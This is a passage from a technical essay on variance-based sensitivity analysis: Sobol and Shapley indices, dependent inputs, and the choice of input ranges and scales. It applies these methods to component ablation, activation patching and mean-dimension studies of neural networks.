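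*Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur, 2011) changes the decomposition itself. It only requires each term to be uncorrelated with the terms for subsets of its own inputs. A pair term is therefore uncorrelated with its two main effects, but the main effects can be correlated with each other. The index of a term is its variance plus its covariances with the other terms, divided by the variance of the output. For Y = 3x1 + 2x2 with a correlation of 0.5, the indices are (9 + 3)/19 = 0.632 and (4 + 3)/19 = 0.368. They sum to 1, and the pair term is zero, as it should be for an additive function.

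Chastaing and colleagues compared ordinary and generalised Sobol indices on Y = X1 + X2 + X1X2 with correlated inputs. Their estimates of the ordinary indices summed to 1.7. The generalised indices are 0.39 for each input and 0.22 for the interaction. Of each 0.39, 0.25 comes from the term's own variance and 0.14 from its covariance with the other main effect. From 1,000 runs, the estimated interaction index averaged only 0.17, because the method finds the interaction term by subtracting all the other estimated terms from the output.

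These indices can be negative. At a correlation of −0.8, x2 in the additive example has an index of (4 − 4.8)/3.4 = −0.24. Owen and Prieur object that x2 would then rank below an input the function ignores, which has an index of zero. They add that the decomposition requires a condition on the joint distribution that rules out distributions in which some combinations of inputs are impossible, and even correlated normal inputs.

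Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, proved that a unique decomposition exists under weaker conditions. Roughly, no group of inputs may determine another exactly, and the dependence between groups must not be too strong. They measure pure interaction by computing ordinary Sobol indices for independent inputs with the same individual distributions. This definition is clear, but it requires running the model on combinations of inputs that may never occur. They name estimation as the first main challenge for their indices, and *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) still describes computing the decomposition as a difficult, open problem. That paper uses TreeHFD, a 2025 algorithm that estimates the terms by fitting ensembles of decision trees to a sample of data.

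### What do Shapley effects give up?

Shapley effects are never negative, always sum to 1, and require only that the output has a finite variance. They adapt a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. If an analyst learns the inputs one at a time, each input gets credit for the additional variance it explains when it is learned. Its Shapley effect is this credit averaged over all possible orders and divided by the total variance.

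In the additive example with a correlation of 0.5, learning x1 first explains 16 of the 19 units of variance and leaves 3 for x2. Learning x2 first explains 12.25 and leaves 6.75 for x1. The Shapley effect averages each input's share over the two orders, which gives (16 + 6.75)/2 ÷ 19 = 0.599 for x1 and 0.401 for x2.

Art Owen proposed the measure for independent inputs in 2014. Song, Nelson and Staum, in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, then made the case for using it with dependent inputs. Owen proved that, if the inputs are independent, the rule divides each interaction equally among the inputs in it:

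Shapley effect of input i = Σ S_u / |u|, summed over all sets u that include i.

In the running example with its interaction restored, x1 and x3 each get half of their pair's 1/14 share of the variance. The Shapley effects are 0.679 for x1, 0.286 for x2 and 0.036 for x3.

This equal division hides the interactions. With independent ±1 inputs, Y = x1 + x2 and Y = x1x2 both give each input a Shapley effect of ½, even though the first function is additive and all of the second's variance comes from interaction. Dependence between inputs adds to the ambiguity. In the model that ignores X2, a correlation of 0.9 gives X2 a Shapley effect of 0.405. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) lists the inability to distinguish interaction from dependence as a limitation of the method. *A Shapley--Owen Index for Interaction Quantification* proposes a separate measure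 for interactions between dependent inputs.

When inputs are dependent, Shapley effects are better suited to screening than Sobol indices. Iooss and Prieur explain that a Shapley effect close to zero means the input contributes little to the variance, whether through interactions or dependence. Neither Sobol index alone supports that conclusion for dependent inputs.

Shapley effects take a lot of computation because they involve all 2^k − 1 sets of k inputs. *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis* (Plischke, Rabitti and Borgonovo) reduces the computational burden from k! × k to 2^k, or from 36 million to about 1,000 for ten inputs, but the burden still doubles with every added input. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (Goda, 2020) gives a method that needs only N(k + 1) runs, if the analyst can sample from the conditional distributions.

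An emulator can also reduce the number of model evaluations needed. Iooss and Prieur used about 730,000 evaluations to estimate the effects directly for a test function with three inputs. A Gaussian process fitted to 200 evaluations gave satisfactory estimates, but accuracy fell quickly when they fitted it to 100 or 50.

### The choice of input ranges

Even when the inputs are independent, the indices depend on both the function and the distribution the analyst chose for its inputs. In the next table, the formula stays Y = 3x1 + 2x2 + x1x3, and only one input's values change at a time.

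| Values of the inputs | S1 | S2 | Share of the x1–x3 interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ±1 | 0.643 | 0.286 | 0.071 |
| x2 is ±2, others ±1 | 0.346 | 0.615 | 0.038 |
| x3 is ±4, others ±1 | 0.310 | 0.138 | 0.552 |
| x3 is −4 or −2, others ±1 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.200 |

Doubling the range of x2 moves it ahead of x1. Widening x3 makes the interaction the largest term. In the last row, the range of x3 is as wide as in the first, but x3 now averages −3, so the product x1x3 contributes −3x1 on average and cancels the main effect of x1, which was the most important input in the first row.

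The ranking of inputs can depend on their range, even when all inputs share the same one. Prieur's function Y = X1² + X2, discussed earlier, has first-order indices of 0.516 for X1 and 0.484 for X2 when both inputs run from 0 to 1. If both run from −1 to 1, the indices become 0.211 and 0.789, and X2 ranks first.

Saltelli and colleagues list sensitivity to the range and shape of the input distributions as a desirable property of a method. This is reasonable when the ranges reflect real uncertainty, because the method should attribute more of the output's uncertainty to poorly known inputs. It becomes a weakness when the ranges are chosen arbitrarily or for convenience. Saltelli and colleagues cite the econometrician Edward Leamer's concern that modellers may adjust the input uncertainties until the output looks acceptable, and they recommend checking for inflated or deflated ranges.

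The remedy is to justify each range and repeat the analysis under plausible alternatives. Repeating it with an emulator requires new simulator runs only if the new ranges extend beyond the region the training runs cover.

### Rare extremes and thresholds

Sobol indices are shares of variance, so rare, extreme outputs can dominate them. Suppose Y = x1 + 100B, where x1 is ±1 with equal probability and B is 1 in one run out of a thousand and otherwise 0. B accounts for 91 per cent of the variance, although Y equals x1 in 99.9 per cent of runs. That share is useful to an analyst who worries about catastrophes, but it misleads one who wants to predict a typical output. B's share is also hard to estimate, because a sample of 500 runs has a 61 per cent chance of never including B = 1, in which case x1 appears to explain all the variance. For some heavy-tailed outputs the variance is infinite, and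 the indices do not exist.

Moment-independent measures compare whole distributions instead of variances. One of these, Emanuele Borgonovo's δ, measures how far the output's distribution shifts, on average, when the analyst learns an input:

δ_i = ½ E[∫ |p(y) − p(y | x_i)| dy]

Here p(y) is the output's density and p(y | x_i) is its density once x_i is known. For discrete outputs, a sum of differences in probability replaces the integral. In the example, δ is 0.5 for x1 and 0.002 for B, which reverses the ranking. But the analyst has to estimate entire distributions, and the δ values of single inputs do not add up to a total that could show how much is due to interactions.

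Variance-based indices of an output can rank the inputs badly when all that matters is whether the output crosses a threshold, such as the load at which a dam fails. In the running example with all inputs at ±1, Y exceeds 5 only when all three inputs are +1. The inputs are therefore equally important for this event, each with a first-order index of 0.143 and a total-effect index of 0.571. But x3 has a total-effect index of only 0.071 for the value of Y, so an analyst might well have discarded it.

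The remedy is to compute the indices for the yes-or-no event itself. That takes many runs if the event is rare. If its probability is one in a thousand, a base sample of 1,000 runs contains one such event on average.

### Interactions depend on the output scale

The logarithm of a product is a sum, as used in the previous section, so taking the logarithm removes all interactions if every factor is positive and depends on a different input. For example, if two independent factors a and b are each 1 or 9 with equal chance, their product is 1, 9, 9 or 81. Starting from a = b = 1, raising either factor adds 8 to the product and raising both adds 80, so the anchored interaction is 80 − 8 − 8 = 64. The ANOVA interaction accounts for 24 per cent of the variance. In logarithms to base 3, the four outputs are 0, 2, 2 and 4, and both kinds of interaction are zero.

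A logarithm can also create interactions. The sum a + b is additive, but interactions account for about 10 per cent of the variance of its logarithm. It therefore makes little sense to say that two inputs interact unless we also state the output's scale.

Some interactions remain under any change of scale that preserves the order of the outputs. In the running example, raising x3 lowers Y when x1 is −1 and raises Y when x1 is +1. On an additive scale, raising x3 would have the same effect whatever the value of x1, so no order-preserving rescaling can make this function additive. Such reversals are therefore stronger evidence about the simulator than a large interaction index on one scale.

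The scale should depend on the purpose of the analysis. A planner who pays for flood damage cares about the amount of money, while a chemist who compares concentrations across several orders of magnitude may care about ratios. Reporting both scales requires no new runs, but the log scale won't work if the output can be zero or negative.

### How often do published analyses vary one input at a time?

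Many published analyses do not vary the inputs together, so they never reach these problems. Saltelli and colleagues selected the 20 most-cited papers from 2012 to 2017 in each of 19 fields, reasoning that these should represent good practice. After removing duplicates and 44 unsuitable papers, they had the sample of 280 mentioned earlier.

Their summary gives the 42 per cent quoted earlier for one-at-a-time analyses and 58 per cent for global ones. Elsewhere the paper gives 34 per cent one-at-a-time, 41 per cent global, and 25 per cent with an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis. The two sets do not quite agree, since excluding that 25 per cent would make the one-at-a-time share 34 out of 75, or 45 per cent. By either count, at least a third of these highly cited papers used one-at-a-time methods, which are adequate only for linear models. Only 7 or 8 per cent of the models were clearly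 linear.

In medicine, 30 papers changed one input at a time and 26 used global methods, compared with 16 and 38 in engineering. Medical researchers often used a proper random sample to find the output's overall uncertainty, but then changed inputs one at a time to explain it.

An earlier review by Ferretti and co-authors counted keywords instead of reading the papers, and found that only a modest fraction used global methods. Saltelli and colleagues think this was probably an underestimate, because a keyword search misses simple global methods such as scatterplots. Their own classification generously counts any analysis that varies several inputs together as global, so the 58 per cent can include papers that ignore correlations between inputs or choose ranges without justification.

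## How does an ablation experiment become a sensitivity analysis?

A climate modeller varies the rate at which particles settle out of the air because the true rate is unknown. There is no such uncertainty about whether an attention head is on, so a researcher who ablates components at random has to invent the distribution of the inputs. Choosing the distribution removes the problem of dependent inputs, but it makes the results depend even more on the researcher's choices.

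### Switches as inputs

Give each of k components a switch z_i that equals 1 when the component is off and 0 when it is on. Component i then adds

(1 − z_i) h_i + z_i r_i

to the running total that later components read, where h_i is its own output and r_i is a replacement, such as zero. The researcher draws each switch independently, with probability q of being 1, runs the network on a prompt and records a score Y. A common score is the logit difference. The network assigns every possible next word a number called a logit, and the logit difference is the correct answer's logit minus that of a wrong alternative.

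The network is now a simulator whose inputs are k two-valued switches. The researcher samples the switches independently, so the ANOVA decomposition over them is unique and exact. The network's activations still depend heavily on one another, since turning off an early head changes the input to every later head, but that dependence is part of how the network computes Y from the switches.

An ablated network can be unrealistic even when the decomposition is exact. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, point out that ablation does not really remove a component but shifts the network's activations away from their usual distribution. Their method, COAR, turns off random sets of components and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. Because each set has a fixed size, the switches are only nearly independent, but with 2,306 components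 the correlation between any two is −0.0004.

The inputs become dependent again if a researcher treats the activations themselves as the inputs. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, replace a component's output with its output on another prompt and put the resulting change in the logit difference into Jansen's formula for the total-effect index, taking the variance across prompts. That formula needs a component that can vary while the others stay fixed, but Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, note that the values of internal components are often deterministically related.

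Guo and colleagues derive a bound on the resulting error. The bound grows with the distance between the activations' joint distribution and an independent one, and with the mismatch between the swap and a true redraw. They treat an index above 1 as a warning sign, because independent inputs could never produce one. No index exceeded 1 in their tests of factual recall, but this is weak evidence that the indices were accurate, because an error that raised an index from 0.2 to 0.7 would still leave it below 1.

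They also apply the formula to zeroing, where it no longer measures a share of variance. Suppose a component adds exactly 2 to the score on every prompt. It contributes nothing to the variance across prompts, yet zeroing it gives a positive index.

### The formula for two components

Every function of two switches has the form

Y = a + b1 z1 + b2 z2 + c z1z2.

Here a is the intact network's score, b1 is the change in score when only component 1 is off, and b2 is the same for component 2. Turning both off changes the score by b1 + b2 + c, so c is the anchored interaction, with the intact network as its reference point.

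To find the ANOVA terms, write each switch as its mean plus a deviation, z_i = q + d_i. The deviation d_i has a mean of zero and a variance of q(1 − q). Substituting gives

Y = constant + (b1 + cq) d1 + (b2 + cq) d2 + c d1d2.

These terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of Y:

- main effect of component 1: (b1 + cq)² q(1 − q)
- main effect of component 2: (b2 + cq)² q(1 − q)
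- interaction: c² q²(1 − q)²

Ablating component 1 alone measures b1. The main effect depends on b1 + cq, the average effect of turning off component 1 when component 2 is off with probability q. With more components, every interaction involving component 1 enters this average. Suppose a head has b1 = −0.1 and an interaction of −0.01 with each of 143 other heads. At q = 0.1, these interactions add −0.143 to its average effect, which is larger in magnitude than the −0.1 measured by ablating the head alone.

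The formula also explains why two forms of activation patching can give different effects for the same component. In noising, researchers run the network on a clean prompt and insert the component's output from a second prompt. In denoising, they run it on the second prompt and insert the component's clean output. Let z1 = 1 if the component's output comes from the second prompt, and z2 = 1 if the rest of the network runs on the second prompt. Noising then measures the size of b1, and denoising measures the size of b1 + c. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two procedures differ by exactly the interaction c. For one head in GPT-2 small, the effect is 0.294 under noising and 2.575 under denoising. The averaged effect b1 + cq moves from the first figure to the second as q rises from 0 to 1, and is 1.43 at q = 0.5.

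### Backups and pairs that are both needed

Suppose two components back each other up, so that the score falls from 1 to 0 only if both are off. Then Y = 1 − z1z2, which gives b1 = b2 = 0 and c = −1, so single ablations have no effect. Now suppose the network needs both components, so that turning off either one reduces the score to 0. Then Y = (1 − z1)(1 − z2), which gives b1 = b2 = −1 and c = 1. The anchored interactions have the same magnitude in both cases, but their shares of the variance can differ greatly.

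| q | Backups: each main effect | Backups: interaction | Both needed: each main effect | Both needed: interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 98% | 50% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 82% | 47% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 47% | 5% | 9% | 82% |

When two components back each other up and q = 0.1, learning that one is off raises the chance of failure only from 1 per cent to 10 per cent. If the network needs both components, learning that one is off makes failure certain, so the main effects explain nearly all of the variance. At q = 0.5, the main effects explain the same share of the variance in both cases, because "on" and "off" are equally likely and swapping them turns one case into the other.

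Suppose a network contains one pair of each kind and its score is the sum of the two. Interactions then account for 33 per cent of the variance at q = 0.5 but only 10 per cent at q = 0.1. At q = 0.1 the backups are rarely off together, so that pair contributes 6 per cent of the total variance. A researcher could report that main effects explain 90 per cent of the variance and miss that single ablations cannot detect half of the network's mechanisms. Whether low-order terms dominate therefore depends on q as well as on the network.

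Lowering q, the probability of ablating each component, has an effect similar to narrowing the input ranges in a physical simulator. When q is small, the variance of a main effect is roughly proportional to q and that of a pair term to q², so lowering q increases the variance from main effects relative to pair terms, provided the single ablations have some effect. But a network with many components can still be far from intact at a small q. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. At q = 0.1, about 14 of them are off in a typical run, and all 144 are on in only about one run in four million. Even at q = 1/144, two or more heads are off in about a quarter of the runs.

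Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component by any score computed from the intact network. They therefore change the reference point by turning off a set of components they already know to be important, then measure how much the effect of each remaining component grows. For a set of three heads, the change in another head's effect is the sum of its seven interactions with them: three pairs, three triples and one among all four heads. This avoids estimating the seven separately, though interactions of opposite sign can cancel. In GPT-2 small, this measure ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best score from the intact network.

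The size of a measured interaction depends on the reference point. If three heads back each other up, so that the score falls only when all three are off, then Y = 1 − z1z2z3. Every pair interaction is then zero when measured from the intact network, but has full size when measured from the network with all three heads off. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) lists formulas for converting averaged terms at q = 0.5 into anchored ones, with everything switched off as the reference point. Researchers who compare published interactions therefore need to check which reference point each paper uses.

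### Evidence that q matters in real networks

Shah and colleagues divided GPT-2 into 64,512 components, each a single vector of weights. They fitted their linear model to runs with 2.5 per cent of the components off, then used it to predict the scores of new runs. When components are switched off independently, the best linear prediction is the sum of the main effects, so the squared correlation between any linear prediction and the true score is at most the first-order share. The average correlations therefore set lower bounds on the first-order shares.

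| Components off | GPT-2: correlation | GPT-2: first-order share | Phi-2: correlation | Phi-2: first-order share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.89 | at least 79% | 0.66 | at least 44% |
| 2.5% | 0.85 | at least 72% | 0.66 | at least 44% |
| 5% | 0.83 | at least 69% | 0.58 | at least 34% |

The GPT-2 correlation falls as more components are ablated, as the formulas predict when single ablations have some effect. A mismatch between training and test runs cannot fully explain this, because the fitted model predicted better with 1 per cent of components ablated than with the 2.5 per cent used to fit it. The figures for Phi-2, a larger language model, are harder to interpret because Shah and colleagues had fewer than two runs for each coefficient they estimated, so noise probably accounts for part of the shortfall.

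Their tests on image classifiers suggest that b1 and b1 + cq differ in practice. With 5 per cent of the components of ResNet-50 off, predictions from the fitted coefficients had a correlation of 0.65 with the true scores, compared with 0.34 for predictions made by adding up the effects of single ablations. Coefficients fitted with 5 per cent of the components off predicted best when few were off, and those fitted with 10 per cent off predicted best when many were off.

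The right value of q depends on the purpose of the experiment. Butler and colleagues wanted to know which attention heads of a Llama model they could delete, so they studied three layers at a time and turned off each head in them with probability 0.5. A researcher who wants to explain how the intact network works has little reason to turn off half of its components.

### What should replace a component's output?

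The coefficients b1 and c also depend on the replacement r_i. Li and Janson explain that a replacement can do harm by deleting information that later components need or by inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. They compared several replacements on GPT-2 small, using prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". Their proposal, optimal ablation, uses the constant that increases the network's loss least. They prove that no other replacement unrelated to the prompt can increase the loss less, so any increase beyond this minimum must come from spoofing.

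| Replacement | Damage relative to the optimal constant, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9.0 times | 0.59 |
| Mean over prompts | 3.0 times | 0.83 |
| Resampled: value on a random prompt | 5.6 times | 0.83 |
| Counterfactual: value on the same prompt with other names | 1.1 times | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 1 | 0.91 |

By this reasoning, almost nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component is an artefact of using zero as the replacement value. In a factorial design, however, optimal constants chosen for one component at a time may not be optimal when several components are ablated at once.

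Spoofing can itself create interactions, because an inserted value may conflict with the components that remain on. Suppose two components each carry a name, and the network's confidence in its answer falls by 1 whenever the names differ. If both replacements come from the same second prompt, turning off one component creates a conflict but turning off both does not, so c = 2 and, at q = 0.5, the interaction accounts for all the variance. If each replacement comes from a different prompt, the names still conflict when both components are off, so c = 1 and the interaction accounts for a third of the variance. A paper that reports resampled ablations should therefore state whether the replacements came from the same prompt.

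The size of the change matters too. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction between a component and the rest of the network is at most the product of three quantities: how far the second prompt moves the component's output, how far it moves everything else, and how sharply the score curves in between. They ranked GPT-2 small's heads by noising and by denoising. The two rankings correlated at 0.996 when the second prompt changed one word from singular to plural, 0.919 when it swapped two names, and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names.

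Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern when they halved components' activations in a small image classifier. The linear model's correlation with the true scores stayed above 0.75 for most fractions up to 40 per cent of the components. When they zeroed the activations instead, the correlation was 0.74 with 10 per cent of the components zeroed and 0.68 with 15 per cent. Halving an output narrows the input's range, so it should make the network look more additive.

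The choice of replacement can also change how components rank. When GPT-2 small completes "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", its top answer is "Yahoo". Guo and colleagues replaced the output of its first MLP layer with that layer's output on "Cologne Carnival can be found in", and "Yahoo" fell to 95th place. Across many such facts, this layer ranked first among 24 groups of components when they swapped outputs between prompts, but ninth when they set outputs to zero. The layer's index was 0.081 when the second prompt asked about the same relation, such as citizenship, and 0.214 when both the subject and the relation differed.

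*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) likewise reports that the effects of patching and zeroing the same components differed by 0.224 to 0.852 on five prompts. By contrast, *Successor Heads* (2023), a study of attention heads that continue sequences such as days of the week, found little difference between mean and resampled ablation. Both replacements come from the component's usual outputs, so this result is little evidence about zeroing.

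### Which score?

A language model computes its logits by adding up the components' outputs, normalising the total and multiplying it by a fixed matrix. Probabilities, losses and accuracy are nonlinear functions of the logits, so they can create interactions. Suppose the logit difference between two answers is 4 in the intact network, and each of two components adds 3 to it. If z1 and z2 are 0 when the corresponding component is intact and 1 when it is ablated, the logit difference is 4 − 3z1 − 3z2, which has no interaction.

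| Score | Both on | One off | Both off | c | Interaction share, q = 0.5 | Interaction share, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 4 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of correct answer | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.12 | −0.36 | 8% | 7% |
| Loss (−log probability) | 0.02 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 1.52 | 21% | 34% |
| Correct (1) or not (0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 33% | 82% |

The network has enough margin to lose either of these components, but not both, and still answer correctly. Measured by accuracy, they therefore look like perfect backups, even though neither takes over from the other. A researcher can distinguish a real backup from spare margin by checking whether either component's effect on the logits grows when the other is off.

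Scores that measure distance from the intact network's predictions can also show an interaction when the effects on the logits simply add. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, using one such score, KL divergence. Turning off ten heads together caused 0.96 times the sum of their separate damage on one type of prompt, but 1.27 to 1.48 times on two others. The paper interprets the excess as dependence between heads. But for small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. Two heads that shift the logits equally in the same direction therefore do four times as much damage together as one does alone, which is twice the sum of their separate damage, even if their effects on the logits add exactly. For ten heads with equal effects, an average correlation of only 0.03 to 0.05 between their shifts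 would produce the reported excess.

Gong and colleagues also use a squared measure but avoid this problem. They compute the change in logits that each component causes, once with the known set on and once with it off, and only then square and compare the two changes. If the effects on the logits add, the two changes are identical and the difference is zero.

### Average over prompts, or treat the prompt as an input?

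A score for a single prompt may not generalise, so researchers often average over many prompts. If they average before they decompose the variance, interactions with opposite signs cancel. Suppose two components back each other up on half of the prompts, where Y = 1 − z1z2, while the network needs both on the other half, where Y = 1 − z1 − z2 + z1z2. The average is

1 − ½z1 − ½z2

which has no interaction at all. The averaged score looks additive at every q, although it is not additive on any prompt.

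The alternative is to treat the type of prompt as one more input, drawn independently of the switches. The variance in this example then divides as follows.

| Term | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two components, main effects | 50% | 50% |
| Prompt type, main effect | 25% | 9% |
| Each component with prompt type | 0 | 32% |
| The two components together | 0 | 0 |
| Both components with prompt type | 25% | 9% |

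The interaction between the components reappears as a three-way term that includes the prompt, so an analyst who stopped at pairs would still miss it. For two components, if c is their interaction on a given prompt, the mean of c² over prompts equals the square of the mean of c plus the variance of c. The square of the mean gives the pair term that remains after averaging, and the variance gives the three-way term that averaging removes.

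Published experiments differ in whether they average over prompts before looking for interactions. Butler and colleagues do, because their score is accuracy over a set of history questions. Shah and colleagues fit a separate linear model to each example, which keeps the differences between prompts visible. The sycophancy results suggest that such differences occur in practice, although the KL score may account for some of the contrast.

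With real prompts, the intact score a also varies, and this variation can be much larger than the variation the switches cause. Subtracting each prompt's intact score before the analysis removes the variation in a without changing b1, b2 or c. The indices still depend on which prompts the researcher samples. A researcher who uses a thousand prompts made from one template with different names cannot detect that an interaction changes sign when the sentence has a different structure.

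## What has been measured in neural networks?

The first measurements of interaction in neural networks varied the network's inputs and left the network itself unchanged. Hoyt and Owen tested the sampling layouts described earlier on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Its inputs are the 784 pixels of an image from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. The network passes each image through 28 small filters and a layer of 128 neurons, then produces one number for each digit from 0 to 9. A final softmax step exponentiates these ten numbers and divides each result by their total to give probabilities. After training on 60,000 images, the network correctly classified 98.5 per cent of the other 10,000.

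The ANOVA decomposition of this function has more than 10^236 terms, but the function's mean dimension is the sum of only 784 total-effect indices. Hoyt and Owen estimated that sum with Jansen's formula on at least a million paths, each redrawing the pixels one at a time. The method requires images with independent pixels, and they tried 13 ways of drawing them. Three of these made each pixel black or white at random, gave it a random shade of grey, or copied its value from a randomly chosen image. The other ten, one per digit, copied each pixel's value from a randomly chosen image of that digit.

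| How the pixels are drawn | Mean dimension before softmax | Mean dimension after softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Black or white | 1.66–1.79 | 8.67–18.69, and 936 for digit 1 |
| Uniform grey | 1.61–1.71 | 5.61–9.90, and 4,109 for digit 1 |
| From all images | 1.70–1.90 | 3.43–8.77 |
| From images of one digit | 1.35–1.92 | 2.83–36.12 |

The ranges cover the ten outputs. The two values for digit 1 are impossible, because a function of 784 inputs cannot have a mean dimension above 784. The probability of a 1 hardly varies across such images, so the estimate divides a noisy sum by a variance close to zero.

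Before softmax, the mean dimension stays between 1.35 and 1.92 (the paper's abstract gives the upper end as 2.0), and Hoyt and Owen conclude that low-order terms dominate. This conclusion is right about very large groups of pixels, since terms with 100 or more inputs account for less than 1 per cent of the variance, but it is less informative about pairs. By the bound given earlier, a mean dimension of 1.35 limits interactions to 35 per cent of the variance, but 1.92 limits them only to 92 per cent, so a function made almost entirely of pair terms could have the upper value.

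Softmax raises every value in the table. Exponentiating a sum gives a product, and products can have a high mean dimension. The increase is smallest when the pixels come from images of the same digit whose probability is measured, with values from 2.88 to 4.20. The largest plausible value, 36.12, is for the probability of a 0 when the pixels come from images of 1s. The choice of output therefore matters much more here than the choice of sampling distribution. But Hoyt and Owen acknowledge a weakness in all 13 distributions. Real images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and independent draws almost always fall outside it.

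### Larger image networks

Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo (2022), in *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks*, tried to use inputs closer to real images. They took CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, and rewrote each photograph as a sum of fixed patterns, with coefficients that are uncorrelated across the data set. An extra layer at the front of the trained network turns the coefficients back into pixels, so the network's output is unchanged. They then replaced one coefficient at a time with its value from another photograph and applied Jansen's formula. The output they analysed was the negative log-probability of the correct class.

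| Network | Mean dimension | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 2.97 | 29.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 5.55 | 21.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 7.91 | 19.2% |

LeNet-5 is a small network from the 1990s, and the numbers in the other two names are their layer counts. Among ResNets, the mean dimension was 6.14 with 18 layers, 6.29 with 34, 7.65 with 50, 8.06 with 101 (in a second set of runs) and 7.80 with 152. Both the mean dimension and the accuracy stopped growing after about 50 layers. Depth cannot fully explain the differences in mean dimension, because the 121-layer DenseNet has a lower mean dimension than the 18-layer ResNet.

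Hahn and colleagues also measured where in a network interactions arise, by treating every neuron as an output. In a network trained on a standard test function, the mean dimension of first-layer neurons averaged 1.008 before the activation function (the nonlinear step applied to each neuron) and 1.189 after it. Interactions can arise even without training. A network with random weights and 200 independent inputs had a mean dimension of 1.86 with ReLU, an activation function that sets negative values to zero, and 1.05 with a smoother activation function. This agrees with the earlier results on kinks and narrow ranges.

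The figures for photographs are less reliable. Uncorrelated weights can still be dependent, and then the sum of the indices is no longer a mean dimension. In the layer-by-layer results for LeNet-5, several layers have average values between 0.79 and 0.90, which is a sign of trouble because a true mean dimension cannot be below 1. The method did recover the known value of 1.24 for the test function, whose three inputs are independent. For the photographs, I would trust the ordering of the networks more than the numbers. The numbers are also not comparable with those for MNIST, because the inputs and the output scale both differ.

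Mean dimension can fall as a network gets wider. In *The twin peaks of learning neural networks*, Demyanenko, Feinauer and colleagues (2024) varied the width of three kinds of network and measured the mean dimension with each input set at random to −1 or +1. The mean dimension rose with width to a peak near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network can just fit all its training examples, and then fell towards a lower value. The test error peaked at about the same width. In most of these experiments, they deliberately mislabelled 10 to 20 per cent of the training examples, which makes both peaks easier to see. They interpret the peak in mean dimension as a sign of overfitting, in which a network with barely enough capacity to memorise noisy labels becomes very sensitive to small changes in its input.

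This does not contradict the results of Hahn and colleagues, whose three main networks all fitted their training data perfectly and differed in depth and design, not width. Random ±1 pixels resemble photographs even less than the inputs of the earlier studies did, but the peak stayed at the same network width when Demyanenko and colleagues drew a digit classifier's pixels from its training data.

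Other researchers have used the indices to explain single predictions. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, describes a method that perturbs regions of an image and uses their total-effect indices to draw a heat map of what the classifier relies on. With quasi-random sampling, it takes half the computing time of earlier black-box methods. Fel and his co-authors also tested heat maps of this general kind with people, and found that the maps helped participants find biases in simple cases but were of little use in complex ones. One explanation he considers is that a heat map shows where the important pixels are but not what the network recognises there.

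### Why pixels are a poor guide to components

A low mean dimension over pixels implies nothing about interactions between components, because the two analyses vary different inputs of different functions. Suppose a network's score is the sum of two pixels, x1 + x2, and that either of two components can supply the whole sum if the other is off. With the switches from the previous section,

Y = (x1 + x2)(1 − z1z2).

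The intact network is perfectly additive in the pixels. But its components are perfect backups for each other, so at q = 0.1 their interaction accounts for 82 per cent of the variance that the switches cause.

The opposite can also happen. Suppose one component computes x1x2, another computes x3x4, and the network adds the results:

Y = (1 − z1)x1x2 + (1 − z2)x3x4.

This is additive in the components on every image. But if the pixels are ±1 with equal probability, the variance of the intact network's output comes entirely from interactions between pairs of pixels. Measuring interactions between components therefore requires intervening on the components.

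### The interaction inside a patching score

Vaidvanathan and colleagues have made the most detailed measurements so far. As the previous section explained, noising (inserting a component's output from a second prompt into a clean run) and denoising (the reverse) differ by the interaction between the component and the rest of the network. Measuring it takes four runs: component and rest both on the clean prompt, both on the second, and the two mixtures. The interaction is

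Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, second) − Y(second, clean) + Y(second, second),

where the first word in each bracket is the prompt for the component and the second word is the prompt for everything else.

Their proof that this quantity depends on curvature has a simple core. Let s be how far the component's output has moved from its value on the second prompt towards its value on the clean one, as a fraction from 0 to 1, and let t be the same fraction for the rest of the network. The four runs are the corners of a square, and the interaction is the average over that square of the rate at which the effect of s changes with t. If δ_M and δ_B are the distances that the component and the rest move, and H is the averaged matrix of second derivatives of the score, then

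interaction = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B.

In one dimension, if the score is z², the component moves z by 1 and the rest moves it by 3, then the second derivative is 2 and the interaction is 1 × 2 × 3 = 6. Halving the component's move halves the interaction, and halving both moves divides it by four. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues gradually moved the outputs of six heads from one prompt's value to the other's, the interaction did grow roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

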